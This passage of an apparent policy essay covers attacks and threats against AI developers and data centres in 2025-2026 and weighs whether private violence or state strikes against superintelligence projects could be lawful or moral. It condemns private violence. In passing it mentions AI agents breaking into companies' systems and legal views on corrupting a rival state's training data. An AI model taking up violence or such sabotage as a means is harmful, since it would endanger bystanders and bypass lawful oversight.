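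Some of these cases are hard to classify. In February an Illinois businessman suggested on Facebook that people start shooting those involved in a local data centre. Police arrested him the same day, and he faces charges of intimidation and harassment. He says the police took his words out of context.

The table lists other incidents. Its sources are UDN, The Advocate, Lubrano's 2026 analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), Wilkins's *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (2026), FOX 5 Atlanta's *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center* and AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

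| Date | Place | Incident | What is known about those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre | An anarchist cell, which issued a statement afterwards |
| 12 April 2026 | San Francisco | Shot from a moving car near Altman's home | Two people arrested on suspicion of negligently firing a gun |
| 22 April 2026 | Manassas, Virginia | False bomb threat at an Amazon building site | No suspect found by October |
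| June 2026 | Washington | Foiled plot against a martial arts event at the White House | Data centres were among the accused group's grievances |
| September 2026 | Montreal | Broken windows and graffiti at the Mila research institute and a nearby AI company | Police suspect about ten people and released the one woman they questioned |
| November 2026 | Fayetteville, Georgia | Written shooting threat at a data centre | No suspect named |
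| November 2026 | South Korea | Threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, made to its chatbot Claude | Police searched a man's home, and he was apparently joking |

Lubrano considers these attacks part of an emerging extremism directed at technology in general, and the fire in Meudon suggests an organised group with a settled ideology. The American cases look more scattered. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation in New York, reported in May that direct threats against people associated with AI were rising. Two months later, its *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that explicit, credible threats still made up only a fraction of online opposition to data centres.

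Mila was also a strange target for the Montreal vandals if they were worried about extinction. It is an academic institute, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could end humanity.

### How campaign groups responded

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Moreno-Gama, who is accused of the April firebombing, had been active on its Discord forum two years before the attack, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. PauseAI banned him after the attack and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for", as Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026) reported. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, also condemned the violence.

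Stop AI is a smaller group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. It says that in November 2025 one of its co-founders assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI company staff. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that month because of a threat.

Stop AI's report to the police about a co-founder is better evidence of a sincere commitment to nonviolence than a condemnation, because it is much harder for a campaign group to do. It also shows that members of a radical but peaceful group are well placed to notice when one of them is becoming dangerous. Members are less likely to call the police if the police treat the whole group as suspects.

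### Whether talk of extinction encourages violence

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, think that apocalyptic talk about AI encourages violence. A listener who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone on Earth, and that politics is too slow to stop them, may conclude that attacking them is self-defence. Even if the speaker adds that violence is wrong, a desperate or unstable listener may pay more attention to the rest of the speech. The document in the Altman case, if Moreno-Gama wrote it, seems to follow this reasoning closely.

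People who defend open warnings reply that the danger may be real. Scientists who warn about nuclear war or climate change also risk alarming someone unstable, but few people think they should stay silent for that reason. If mentioning extinction is incitement, the heads of the leading AI companies have also committed it. Altman signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After the attack on his home he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but he also wrote that fear of AI was justified.

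Defenders can also point out that someone who wants to prevent extinction still needs a reason to think violence would help. Yudkowsky, who is probably more confident of extinction than any other prominent writer, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that individual violence would not stop AI development. A warning about extinction is more dangerous if it doesn't address whether violence would help.

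The incidents don't clearly support either side. No public evidence connects the shots fired at Gibson's home to fears of extinction, and most of the reported threats were about local building projects. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that some researchers partly blame the industry, because telling people that AI will disrupt their lives whatever they do can make them desperate. Extinction warnings and industry advertising can both leave people feeling that lawful action won't make a difference.

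In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political messages that were identical except that some used mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, though not among people in general. This suggests that the wording of a warning matters, but Kalmoe measured attitudes, and very few people who say in a survey that violence is acceptable ever commit any. He also didn't test calm statements about a frightening risk.

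Ball and Weiss-Blatt's objection to language that portrays individual developers as murderers is therefore stronger than their objection to predictions of extinction. One unproven case, in which the defence claims psychosis, isn't enough to establish whether a warning caused an attack.

### Violent and peaceful campaigns compared

The best-known comparison of violent and peaceful campaigns is *Why Civil Resistance Works* by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, first published as an article in 2008. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to nonviolent campaigns attracting more people. Parents, pensioners and cautious people will join a march or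 a strike but not a guerrilla army, and soldiers are more reluctant to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours.

Violent campaigns may have failed more often partly because they faced harsher governments, although Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for this. Critics also object that crowds rioted during many of the campaigns counted as nonviolent. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of them had succeeded in the previous decade, compared with 8 per cent of violent campaigns.

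The study included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so it would have excluded a lone attacker. Stopping AI is also a different aim from bringing down a dictator. The explanation based on numbers still seems relevant, because a movement that wants new laws needs voters.

Max Abrahms studied smaller groups in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He found that 28 organisations the US government listed as terrorist had achieved three of their 42 political goals, or 7 per cent. Groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none. Abrahms thinks this is because people judge a group's aims by its actions, so the victims of a bombing conclude that the bombers want to destroy their society and see no point in making concessions. His list came from 2001 and leaves out any group that had already won and disbanded, which biases the result somewhat.

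Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines how protests by black Americans between 1960 and 1972 affected voters. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. To isolate the effect of violence, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain kept people at home, so wetter places had less rioting for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that the riots moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, and probably decided that year's election. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lower figure would matter in a close race.

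Experiments can isolate the effect of violence on people's reactions. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg had participants read news reports about white nationalists and the anti-racist protesters who opposed them. When the reports described the anti-racists as violent, participants thought them less reasonable, supported them less and supported the white nationalists more. Violence by the white nationalists did little to lower participants' opinion of them, because it was already low.

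Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff later ran six experiments on other causes, including animal rights and abortion, for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six and for the cause itself in five. These tactics included blocking roads and damaging property, so campaigners can lose support without hurting anyone.

### Evidence that violence sometimes helps

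Some of the same researchers have also found the opposite effect. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg told 2,772 participants about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or against climate change. Some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

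These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The violent group loses support, but a peaceful group may gain some if people can tell the two apart. Participants in the experiment read short, neutral descriptions that kept the groups separate. PauseAI did not have that separation in April, because news reports mentioned the suspect's presence on its forum. Outside the experiment, a movement's opponents also try to link moderates with extremists, and police may not distinguish between them carefully.

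The historical record on whether militancy or violence helps a political cause is mixed. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate civil rights groups received more money from outside supporters as other groups became more militant. In 2015, however, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 large nonviolent campaigns and found no general benefit from an armed group fighting for the same cause. Armed groups tended to reduce participation in the peaceful campaign. A riot can also bring local policy gains. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands showed in 2019 that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot. Unlike an attack by one person, that riot expressed the anger of a large community whose grievances many voters already recognised.

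Attacks on abortion clinics in the United States are more similar to attacks on AI companies, because the attackers want to stop a lawful activity by frightening the people who do it. In *Aftershocks* (2011), the economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer counted more than 300 acts of extreme violence against abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. The attacks reduced abortion services where they took place, but many women travelled elsewhere, so the overall effect was much smaller.

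The murder of George Tiller in Kansas in 2009 had a larger local effect. Tiller was one of very few American doctors who performed abortions late in pregnancy, and his family closed his clinic permanently. Another clinic didn't open in the building until 2013. The murder had this effect because few people provided the service and others had little wish to take over. But it didn't end legal abortion. After an earlier murder, Congress had made it a federal crime to block or attack clinics. Opponents of abortion won in the Supreme Court in 2022 through decades of elections and judicial appointments.

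An older example of violence against machines is from 1830, when English farm labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the same scale for years. But thousands of labourers took part, and many farmers gained so little from the machines that they were happy to do without them. The government still transported nearly 500 people to Australia and hanged 19.

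### What this means for AI

AI companies would be much harder to stop than clinics or threshing machines. An attack on one person or company, like the arrest of a single developer, would leave the others free to continue the same work.

Fear might persuade some engineers to leave, but economists' estimates suggest that keeping them would be cheap. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, based largely on the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. Suppose an engineer thinks that working at an AI company adds one chance in 100,000 a year of dying in an attack. The extra pay that would compensate him is:

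$13,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $130 a year

People fear deliberate violence more than the odds justify, so some researchers would want far more than this to stay, and a few would leave no matter what the company offered. But frontier developers pay their researchers so well that even a hundred times this amount would not be a serious obstacle. Tiller's colleagues had no comparable reward for taking his place, and they also faced public hostility.

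Threats against local officials could stop an individual data centre, because a small council may approve or reject it by a few votes. But the company would then probably build in another county, and the threats would not reduce the national supply of chips. They might also lead the officials most willing to listen to residents to resign.

Violence could also make a pause harder to enact. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act needs support from people who don't yet have strong views about AI, and the experiments suggest these people would become less supportive of a cause they associated with murder. If a large attack succeeded, companies could justify greater secrecy about their sites and staff. That secrecy would make it harder for inspectors and journalists to do their work, and for employees to report a dangerous project.

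### What the violence has changed so far

Companies were spending heavily on protection before April 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that ten large technology companies had spent more than $45 million on security for their chief executives in 2024. No comparable total for 2026 is available yet, and private companies such as OpenAI don't have to disclose their spending. Even if the $45 million doubled, the increase would be less than a tenth of the price of the data centre in Gibson's district. The burden may be heavier for local police. The Police1 opinion piece *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* calls on companies to help police forces plan and train for emergencies at these sites.

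Peaceful opponents have attracted more official attention. Federal and local agencies have circulated warnings about "anti-tech extremism", according to a *WIRED* investigation summarised in SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*. The FBI told *WIRED* that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. *Feds Targeting "Anti-Tech Extremism" as AI Backlash Spreads*, in the conservative magazine *The New American*, objects that the label can also cover privacy campaigners and residents who don't want a data centre. That worry is reasonable, because a category defined by what people oppose will include many who would never hurt anyone.

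Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic is building a system to monitor activism against AI. A company needs to watch for threats to its staff, but activists who expect it to record their names may stop attending lawful protests.

Police have arrested residents at public meetings, and officials have received threats (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). Some councils have stopped taking public comments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. It is hard to tell how much of this is a response to violence, and some of the arrests would probably have happened anyway, because angry residents were disrupting meetings before anyone shot at Gibson's house. Closing meetings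 to the public may also increase the danger, because it takes away a lawful way to object.

Public opinion has not visibly turned in favour of AI. An NBC News survey found that 46 per cent of registered voters had a negative view of it, and in a CNN poll in September nearly nine in ten Americans were more worried than excited about the growing number of data centres. These polls are compatible with the experiments, because they asked about the technology rather than the people campaigning against it. Most voters may never have connected the two attackers with any movement. Nobody has published a survey that isolates the effect of the April attacks. By September, AI agents breaking into other companies' systems had also given people a more important reason to worry.

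Opponents of data centres have succeeded mostly through ordinary politics. By August more than 500 towns had restricted construction, according to Tom's Hardware. New York had also introduced the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres, which it presented as a way to keep down electricity bills and protect the environment. These measures limit where companies can build, but a developer can still move its project to another state.

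## Whether force could be lawful or morally justified

Force that works can still be illegal or morally wrong. National law governs what a state may do to developers on its territory, while the United Nations Charter, other treaties and long-standing custom govern the use of force between states.

### When one state may attack another

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits member states from using or threatening force against another state. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful whenever carrying it out would be. A government that threatened to bomb any foreign ASI project could therefore break the law before it attacked. The upper stages of MAIM depend on such threats.

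Lawyers generally recognise three situations in which force is lawful: the state concerned consents, the UN Security Council authorises it, or the state using it is defending itself or an ally. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which on a strict reading means that a state must wait until the attack has taken place. The International Court of Justice supported this reading in a case about American actions in Nicaragua, according to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*.

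Many lawyers also accept some pre-emptive attacks, in which a state hits an opponent who is about to strike. They judge these attacks by a test that came from a dispute over a steamboat, the *Caroline*. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and set fire to the boat, which was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A preventive attack, on a danger that may arise later, fails this test.

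A strike on a foreign training run would almost certainly fail it too. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen found it "extremely unlikely" that the United States could treat China's AI development as an imminent armed attack. Training a model doesn't hurt anyone by itself, and the builder may have no plan to attack. If the fear is that the builder will lose control of its AI, there is no attacker to defend against.

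The best legal case for a strike would be that it was the last chance to act. Some governments and scholars argue that a state facing weapons of mass destruction cannot wait until an attack is near. This argument is stronger for ASI than for nuclear weapons, because a country can deter a nuclear-armed rival but perhaps not one that already has ASI.

In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, rejects the argument. He thinks it would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war, and says the great majority of states and lawyers don't accept it. Even under a narrower version, he would want persuasive evidence that the opponent could launch a serious attack, had taken concrete steps towards one, and could be stopped only by force. Nobody could provide such evidence about an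 ASI that doesn't exist yet.

A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a rule to save something essential from a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil. No government protested. The case resembles an AI accident because nobody was attacking Britain, but the target was an abandoned wreck, not a building on another state's soil. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, necessity can't excuse breaking the most fundamental rules of international law, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

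Secret sabotage is easier to defend legally than an airstrike. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting the data China uses to train AI would probably not amount to force. It could still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another over matters that are the other's to decide, but they believe a carefully designed operation could avoid this. Their argument is harder to apply to MAIM, because MAIM aims to make a government abandon a policy, which is much closer to coercion than secretly corrupting some of its data.

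### The Security Council's verdict on Osirak

The clearest ruling on a preventive attack against another country's technology concerns Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Israel said it had acted in self-defence. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council rejected this claim in *Resolution 487 (1981)* and condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. All 15 members voted in favour, including the United States. The Council considered Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under international inspection, but it imposed no sanctions.

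Iraq's cooperation with inspectors mattered a great deal. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the IAEA, which testified that they had been satisfactory so far. Israel had never joined the treaty. The Council called the raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system, presumably because states have less reason to admit inspectors if a neighbour may bomb them anyway. It also recognised every state's right to pursue "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes, a phrase that could easily cover AI.

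The ban on force protects every state, whether or not it has passed an inspection. No international agency inspects AI projects, so a government that bombed a foreign data centre could argue that the Osirak precedent doesn't apply because no inspector had approved the site, but this argument would be weak. A state that had satisfied AI inspectors would have an even stronger claim to protection, as Iraq did in 1981.

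Governments have not applied the precedent consistently. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 drew little public protest. The United States voted to condemn Israel in 1981 but bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Gill argues that silence about such attacks doesn't create a right to carry them out, because a new rule forms only if states accept it as law.

Gill accepts that some unlawful uses of force may be excusable. His possible examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999 and the 2007 attack in Syria. In all three, he says, there was almost no chance of a negotiated settlement, and the states that used force used only as much as the emergency required. A strike on a data centre might meet these conditions one day, but it could not have done so in 2026, when the United States and China had barely begun to talk about AI.

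### Permission from the Security Council or by treaty

The Security Council can authorise force before anyone has attacked. It must find a threat to the peace, and find that measures such as sanctions would be inadequate or have failed. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so a dangerous AI project could presumably qualify.

Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, thought that governments with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the UN Security Council. In a passage quoted in iranians.global's *Expert Opinions*, he argued that if the Council refused, there would by definition be time to try something else. This is doubtful for ASI. If a project might finish within weeks, a refusal would show only that some members disagreed, and there might be no time for alternatives.

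The veto is a bigger obstacle. The Council needs nine votes to authorise force, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block the decision. A member involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the United Nations Charter, but not when it votes on force. The United States and China, the countries most likely to build ASI, could therefore each veto the use of force against themselves.

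States can also consent to force by treaty. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But governments may later disagree about what they agreed to. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded the island in 1974, but Cyprus denied that the treaty allowed an invasion.

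Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would agree that cyber sabotage, chip seizures and even military strikes do not count as aggression if they meet the treaty's requirements. The treaty's Executive Council could take measures against a member whose attack it later found unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. The draft also invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that ASI could develop so quickly that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Members can't settle by treaty whether such action is lawful, because under Article 103 the Charter overrides any other treaty.

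Treaties have even less power over states that don't join them. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state agrees to them in writing. If a country refused to join a ban on ASI, its ASI project would not violate the ban, and the members' agreement to bomb violators would give them no right to bomb the project. The ban could become binding on outsiders if states came to treat it as customary law. Even then, the project's illegality wouldn't make an airstrike lawful, because a breach of international law doesn't normally entitle other states to use force.

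A coalition can't lawfully threaten a country into signing either. Under the same convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by using or threatening force in violation of the Charter. This complicates the argument of Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect fear of sabotage to help persuade states to accept inspections. Inspections that a country accepted only because it feared missiles would have no legal basis. The rule does not cover economic pressure, so refusing to sell chips to a country until it joined would not make the treaty void.

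### Data centres as targets in war

Once a war has begun, separate rules determine what each side may attack, and they bind the aggressor and the victim equally. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis of the March 2026 strikes in the Gulf, explains how these rules apply to data centres. An attacker may target a building only if the building contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage.

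A data centre that stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI would normally qualify as a military target. The particular building must be serving military operations at the time of the attack, as the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). It is not enough that its owner has a contract with an army, or that a model now in military use was once trained there. Future military use can also make a building a target, but the attacker must be almost certain of it. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

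These rules would forbid many strikes aimed at preventing ASI, even between countries already at war. A company training a commercial model is not contributing to military action, and the fear that its model might win a future war is speculation. Attackers also have to know what a data centre does before they hit it. Iranian state television claimed that Iran had attacked the Amazon sites to find out how they supported the enemy, which is not a lawful reason. But the lawyers writing in Just Security reached no firm verdict on the strikes, because no public evidence showed whether any armed forces were using the buildings.

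Many data centres serve both civilians and armed forces. On the prevailing view, military use makes the whole building a lawful target, but the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts damage to the civilian servers inside as part of that harm, but the United States and Israel don't. The Committee would also expect the attacker to use a more precise method if feasible, such as a cyber operation against only the military servers.

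Attackers must also consider foreseeable harm elsewhere, for example to patients whose hospital depends on the data centre, but they don't have to consider mere inconvenience. Losing access to a bank account therefore counts only if it leads to something like severe hunger. That threshold seems very high in a society where people pay for nearly everything by phone.

The law on data and on staff is less settled. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether data itself can be a military target. It also notes that civilian staff may lose their protection from attack if they take a direct part in the fighting. Training a commercial model clearly does not count as taking a direct part.

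### The moral argument for a strike

Supporters of a strike might accept all this and still argue that governments should break the law to save humanity. Their argument needs five premises:

1. The AI project creates a grave danger.
2. The people and property under attack contribute to it.
3. The attack would avert the danger, or a large part of it.
4. Nothing milder would.
5. The harm the attack does would be proportionate to the harm it prevents.

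Human extinction is as grave as a danger can be, but philosophers of war also ask how close the danger is and whether anyone intends it. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would make the danger much greater. An ASI project might meet the last condition, but it wouldn't meet the first if its developer could cause a catastrophe only by accident.

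Walzer also allows states to break the ordinary rules of war in a "supreme emergency", such as Britain's in 1940, when a Nazi victory was both horrifying and close. Researchers disagree about whether ASI is close. Walzer suggested in 2002 that modern weapons might have reduced the moral difference between pre-emptive and preventive attacks, so his views do not rule out a strike. But he was writing about hostile governments, not companies that might make a terrible mistake.

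In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban rejects any general right to preventive war but makes an exception for a state facing a serious threat from a rogue state. He limits the exception to the threatened state and excludes dangers whose gravity doesn't depend on the target's intentional actions. An accidental loss of control over ASI seems to fall outside this exception, although one could reply that the developer takes the risk intentionally. Limiting the right to the threatened state would restrict very little here, because ASI would threaten every country, so all of them could claim a right to attack.

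Even if the danger is real, a strike might hurt people who aren't responsible for it. Jeff McMahan argues that people are liable to defensive harm when they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat. In one example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car, which heads towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to defensive harm because she chose to drive, which puts others at risk. Many philosophers find this too harsh. If McMahan is right, however, AI developers can't escape responsibility just by having good intentions.

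But a strike on a data centre would mostly hurt other people. It could kill guards and technicians, or patients in a hospital that depended on the building's computers. If the other country retaliated, many of the dead would have had nothing to do with AI. None of these bystanders is liable on McMahan's account, so an attacker would have to justify killing them as the lesser evil, which requires a much larger and more certain benefit than harming someone responsible for the threat does. McMahan also thinks the law should continue to protect civilians in general, partly because attackers would misjudge who was responsible.

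The evidence that force would avert the danger is weak. Earlier attacks on weapons programmes usually delayed them at most, and the raid on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret bomb programme. A delay could still be valuable if governments used it to agree on a treaty. Supporters of a strike therefore have to explain what would happen during the delay, and why bombing a rival would make it more willing to negotiate.

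Governments have hardly tried milder measures, so it is also hard to argue that none would work. They could negotiate inspections, restrict chips or agree not to build ASI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines another option, in which a country that leads in AI reassures others that it would not use its advantage to dominate them. This might keep frightened rivals from starting a preventive war, but only if they believed the promise, and it would do little to stop the leading country from losing control of its AI. Still, reassurance is far less destructive than a strike, and a government can try it first.

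### An example with numbers

Whether the harm would be proportionate depends on several probabilities. Suppose a project has a chance *c* of killing all 8 billion people on Earth if nobody interferes. A strike would remove a share *r* of that danger, but it has a chance *e* of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people. Leaving aside deaths at the site, the strike saves more lives than it costs on average when:

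c × r × 8 billion > e × 2 billion, or c × r > e/4

In the table's first row, the danger is 10 per cent, a strike removes a fifth of it, and the chance of nuclear war is 5 per cent. The other rows change these assumptions slightly.

| Assumptions | c | r | e | Average deaths prevented | Average deaths caused | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 5% | 160 million | 100 million | Strike |
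| Smaller danger | 6% | 20% | 5% | 96 million | 100 million | Wait |
| Less effective strike | 10% | 12% | 5% | 96 million | 100 million | Wait |
| Higher risk of war | 10% | 20% | 9% | 160 million | 180 million | Wait |
| All three a fifth worse | 8% | 16% | 6% | 102 million | 120 million | Wait |
| All three a fifth better | 12% | 24% | 4% | 230 million | 80 million | Strike |

Nobody knows these probabilities anywhere near precisely enough. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, and the mean was about 14 per cent. These estimates were for AI in general, not a single project. But if a government used them for *c* and kept the table's other starting assumptions, the calculation would favour waiting at the median and a strike at the mean.

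Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 90 per cent would favour a strike that removed as little as 1.4 per cent of that risk. But if the strike drove the work into secret sites and made a catastrophe 5 per cent more likely, it would raise the expected death toll by 360 million, even without a nuclear war.

Counting future generations also changes the calculation, because the survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, whereas extinction is permanent. If extinction were ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the starting assumptions would favour a strike even if *c* were only 0.7 per cent. But mistakenly increasing the danger of ASI would then also be ten times as bad.

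Uncertainty about a threat counts against a strike partly because governments make biased estimates. Luban argues that reasonable people will always disagree about such risks, and that leaders judge badly when the stakes are high. A frightened government is likely to overestimate both the danger and its own ability to remove it. After a preventive attack, nobody can find out whether the original threat was real, so governments can't easily learn from their mistakes. Still, uncertainty alone does not show that a government should wait, since waiting could also end in disaster.

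A government that acts on its own calculation also has to accept that its rivals may do the same. In *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), the economist John Quiggin raised this problem in reply to the American judge Richard Posner, who had used a simple numerical example to defend pre-emptive war. Quiggin broadly agreed that people should judge actions by their consequences, but he distinguished the consequences of a single attack from those of a general rule that allows such attacks. Luban cites Henry Kissinger's warning before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that a universal right to make such attacks would let India and Pakistan attack each other.

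The philosopher Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, explains why the rule against preventive war matters. When states generally don't strike first, each can safely wait, and waiting makes the others safer too. If preventive war becomes acceptable, each state has reason to attack before its rival does, and the rival knows it. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who will attack whatever anyone else does, because restraint can't make them less dangerous. This exception does little to justify a strike against a hostile ASI. The ASI might also attack whatever anyone else does, but the strike would hit a country whose government does respond to threats.

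Governments seem unlikely to take this gamble soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that leaders without concrete evidence will probably dismiss ASI as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The same complacency could lead governments to neglect the danger of AI escaping control.

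### Why private violence is wrong

The case against private attacks such as those of April 2026 is much stronger. They would be wrong even if they had some chance of slowing AI development. The attacker acts on his own estimate of a risk that experts dispute, and he decides for everyone else whether that estimate justifies hurting someone.

A large number of people acting on their own judgement makes a bad decision more likely, even if they all mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose an attack would do more harm than good, and each person who considers it has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they judge independently and anyone who reaches that conclusion acts, the chance of at least one attack is:

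1 − 0.98ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of people. The chance is 2 per cent for one person, 18 per cent for ten and 87 per cent for a hundred. The person who acts is likely to be the one who has made the largest mistake. Someone almost alone in thinking an attack is right should take that as evidence that he is wrong.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to the others, or defer to what the group would decide. Campaign groups such as PauseAI also fear ASI but reject violence, so a would-be attacker who followed this advice would not attack. Murder takes away the victim's freedom to disagree, which publishing an argument or resigning in protest does not do. This difference is one reply to the objection that deferring to others would also have silenced many dissenters who turned out to be right.

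Opponents of AI also have lawful alternatives. They can vote, strike, sue, report violations and campaign for a ban, and members of Congress have introduced a bill for one. American courts have rejected the claim that a sincere belief in a terrible wrong justifies killing to stop it. In Florida in 1994, Paul Hill shot dead a doctor who performed abortions, along with the doctor's volunteer escort. He wanted to argue that he acted to save unborn children, but the judge barred this defence, and the state executed him in 2003.

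Supporters of violence sometimes point to people who tried to kill Hitler. Georg Elser, a carpenter, planted a bomb in a Munich beer hall in November 1939. Hitler left before it exploded, and it killed eight people. Many Germans now honour Elser, though some philosophers have criticised him for the deaths of bystanders. Even his defenders rely on facts that have no equivalent in the case of AI. Hitler had already started a war of conquest, he held enormous personal power, and Germans had no lawful way to remove him.

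A private attacker also has no authority to endanger other people without their consent. A fire can spread to a neighbour's house, and a shooting can provoke revenge or turn the public against peaceful campaigners. The complaint that AI companies are also risking everyone's life without permission is serious, and it is a good reason for governments to restrict them. But it does not authorise a private attack, because a lone attacker does not answer to voters and courts as a government does, and can be held to account only after the harm is done.

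### Strong enforcement and the danger to liberty

Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that governments may need much stronger powers to prevent some dangers. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far mostly through luck.

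Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Some people would also cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

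Stopping forbidden projects could require extremely effective policing and much stronger global government. To show how far this might go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI and human officers watch for signs of such a project. He does not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledges that a despot could abuse it. But he says even this might be justified if the alternative were the destruction of civilisation.

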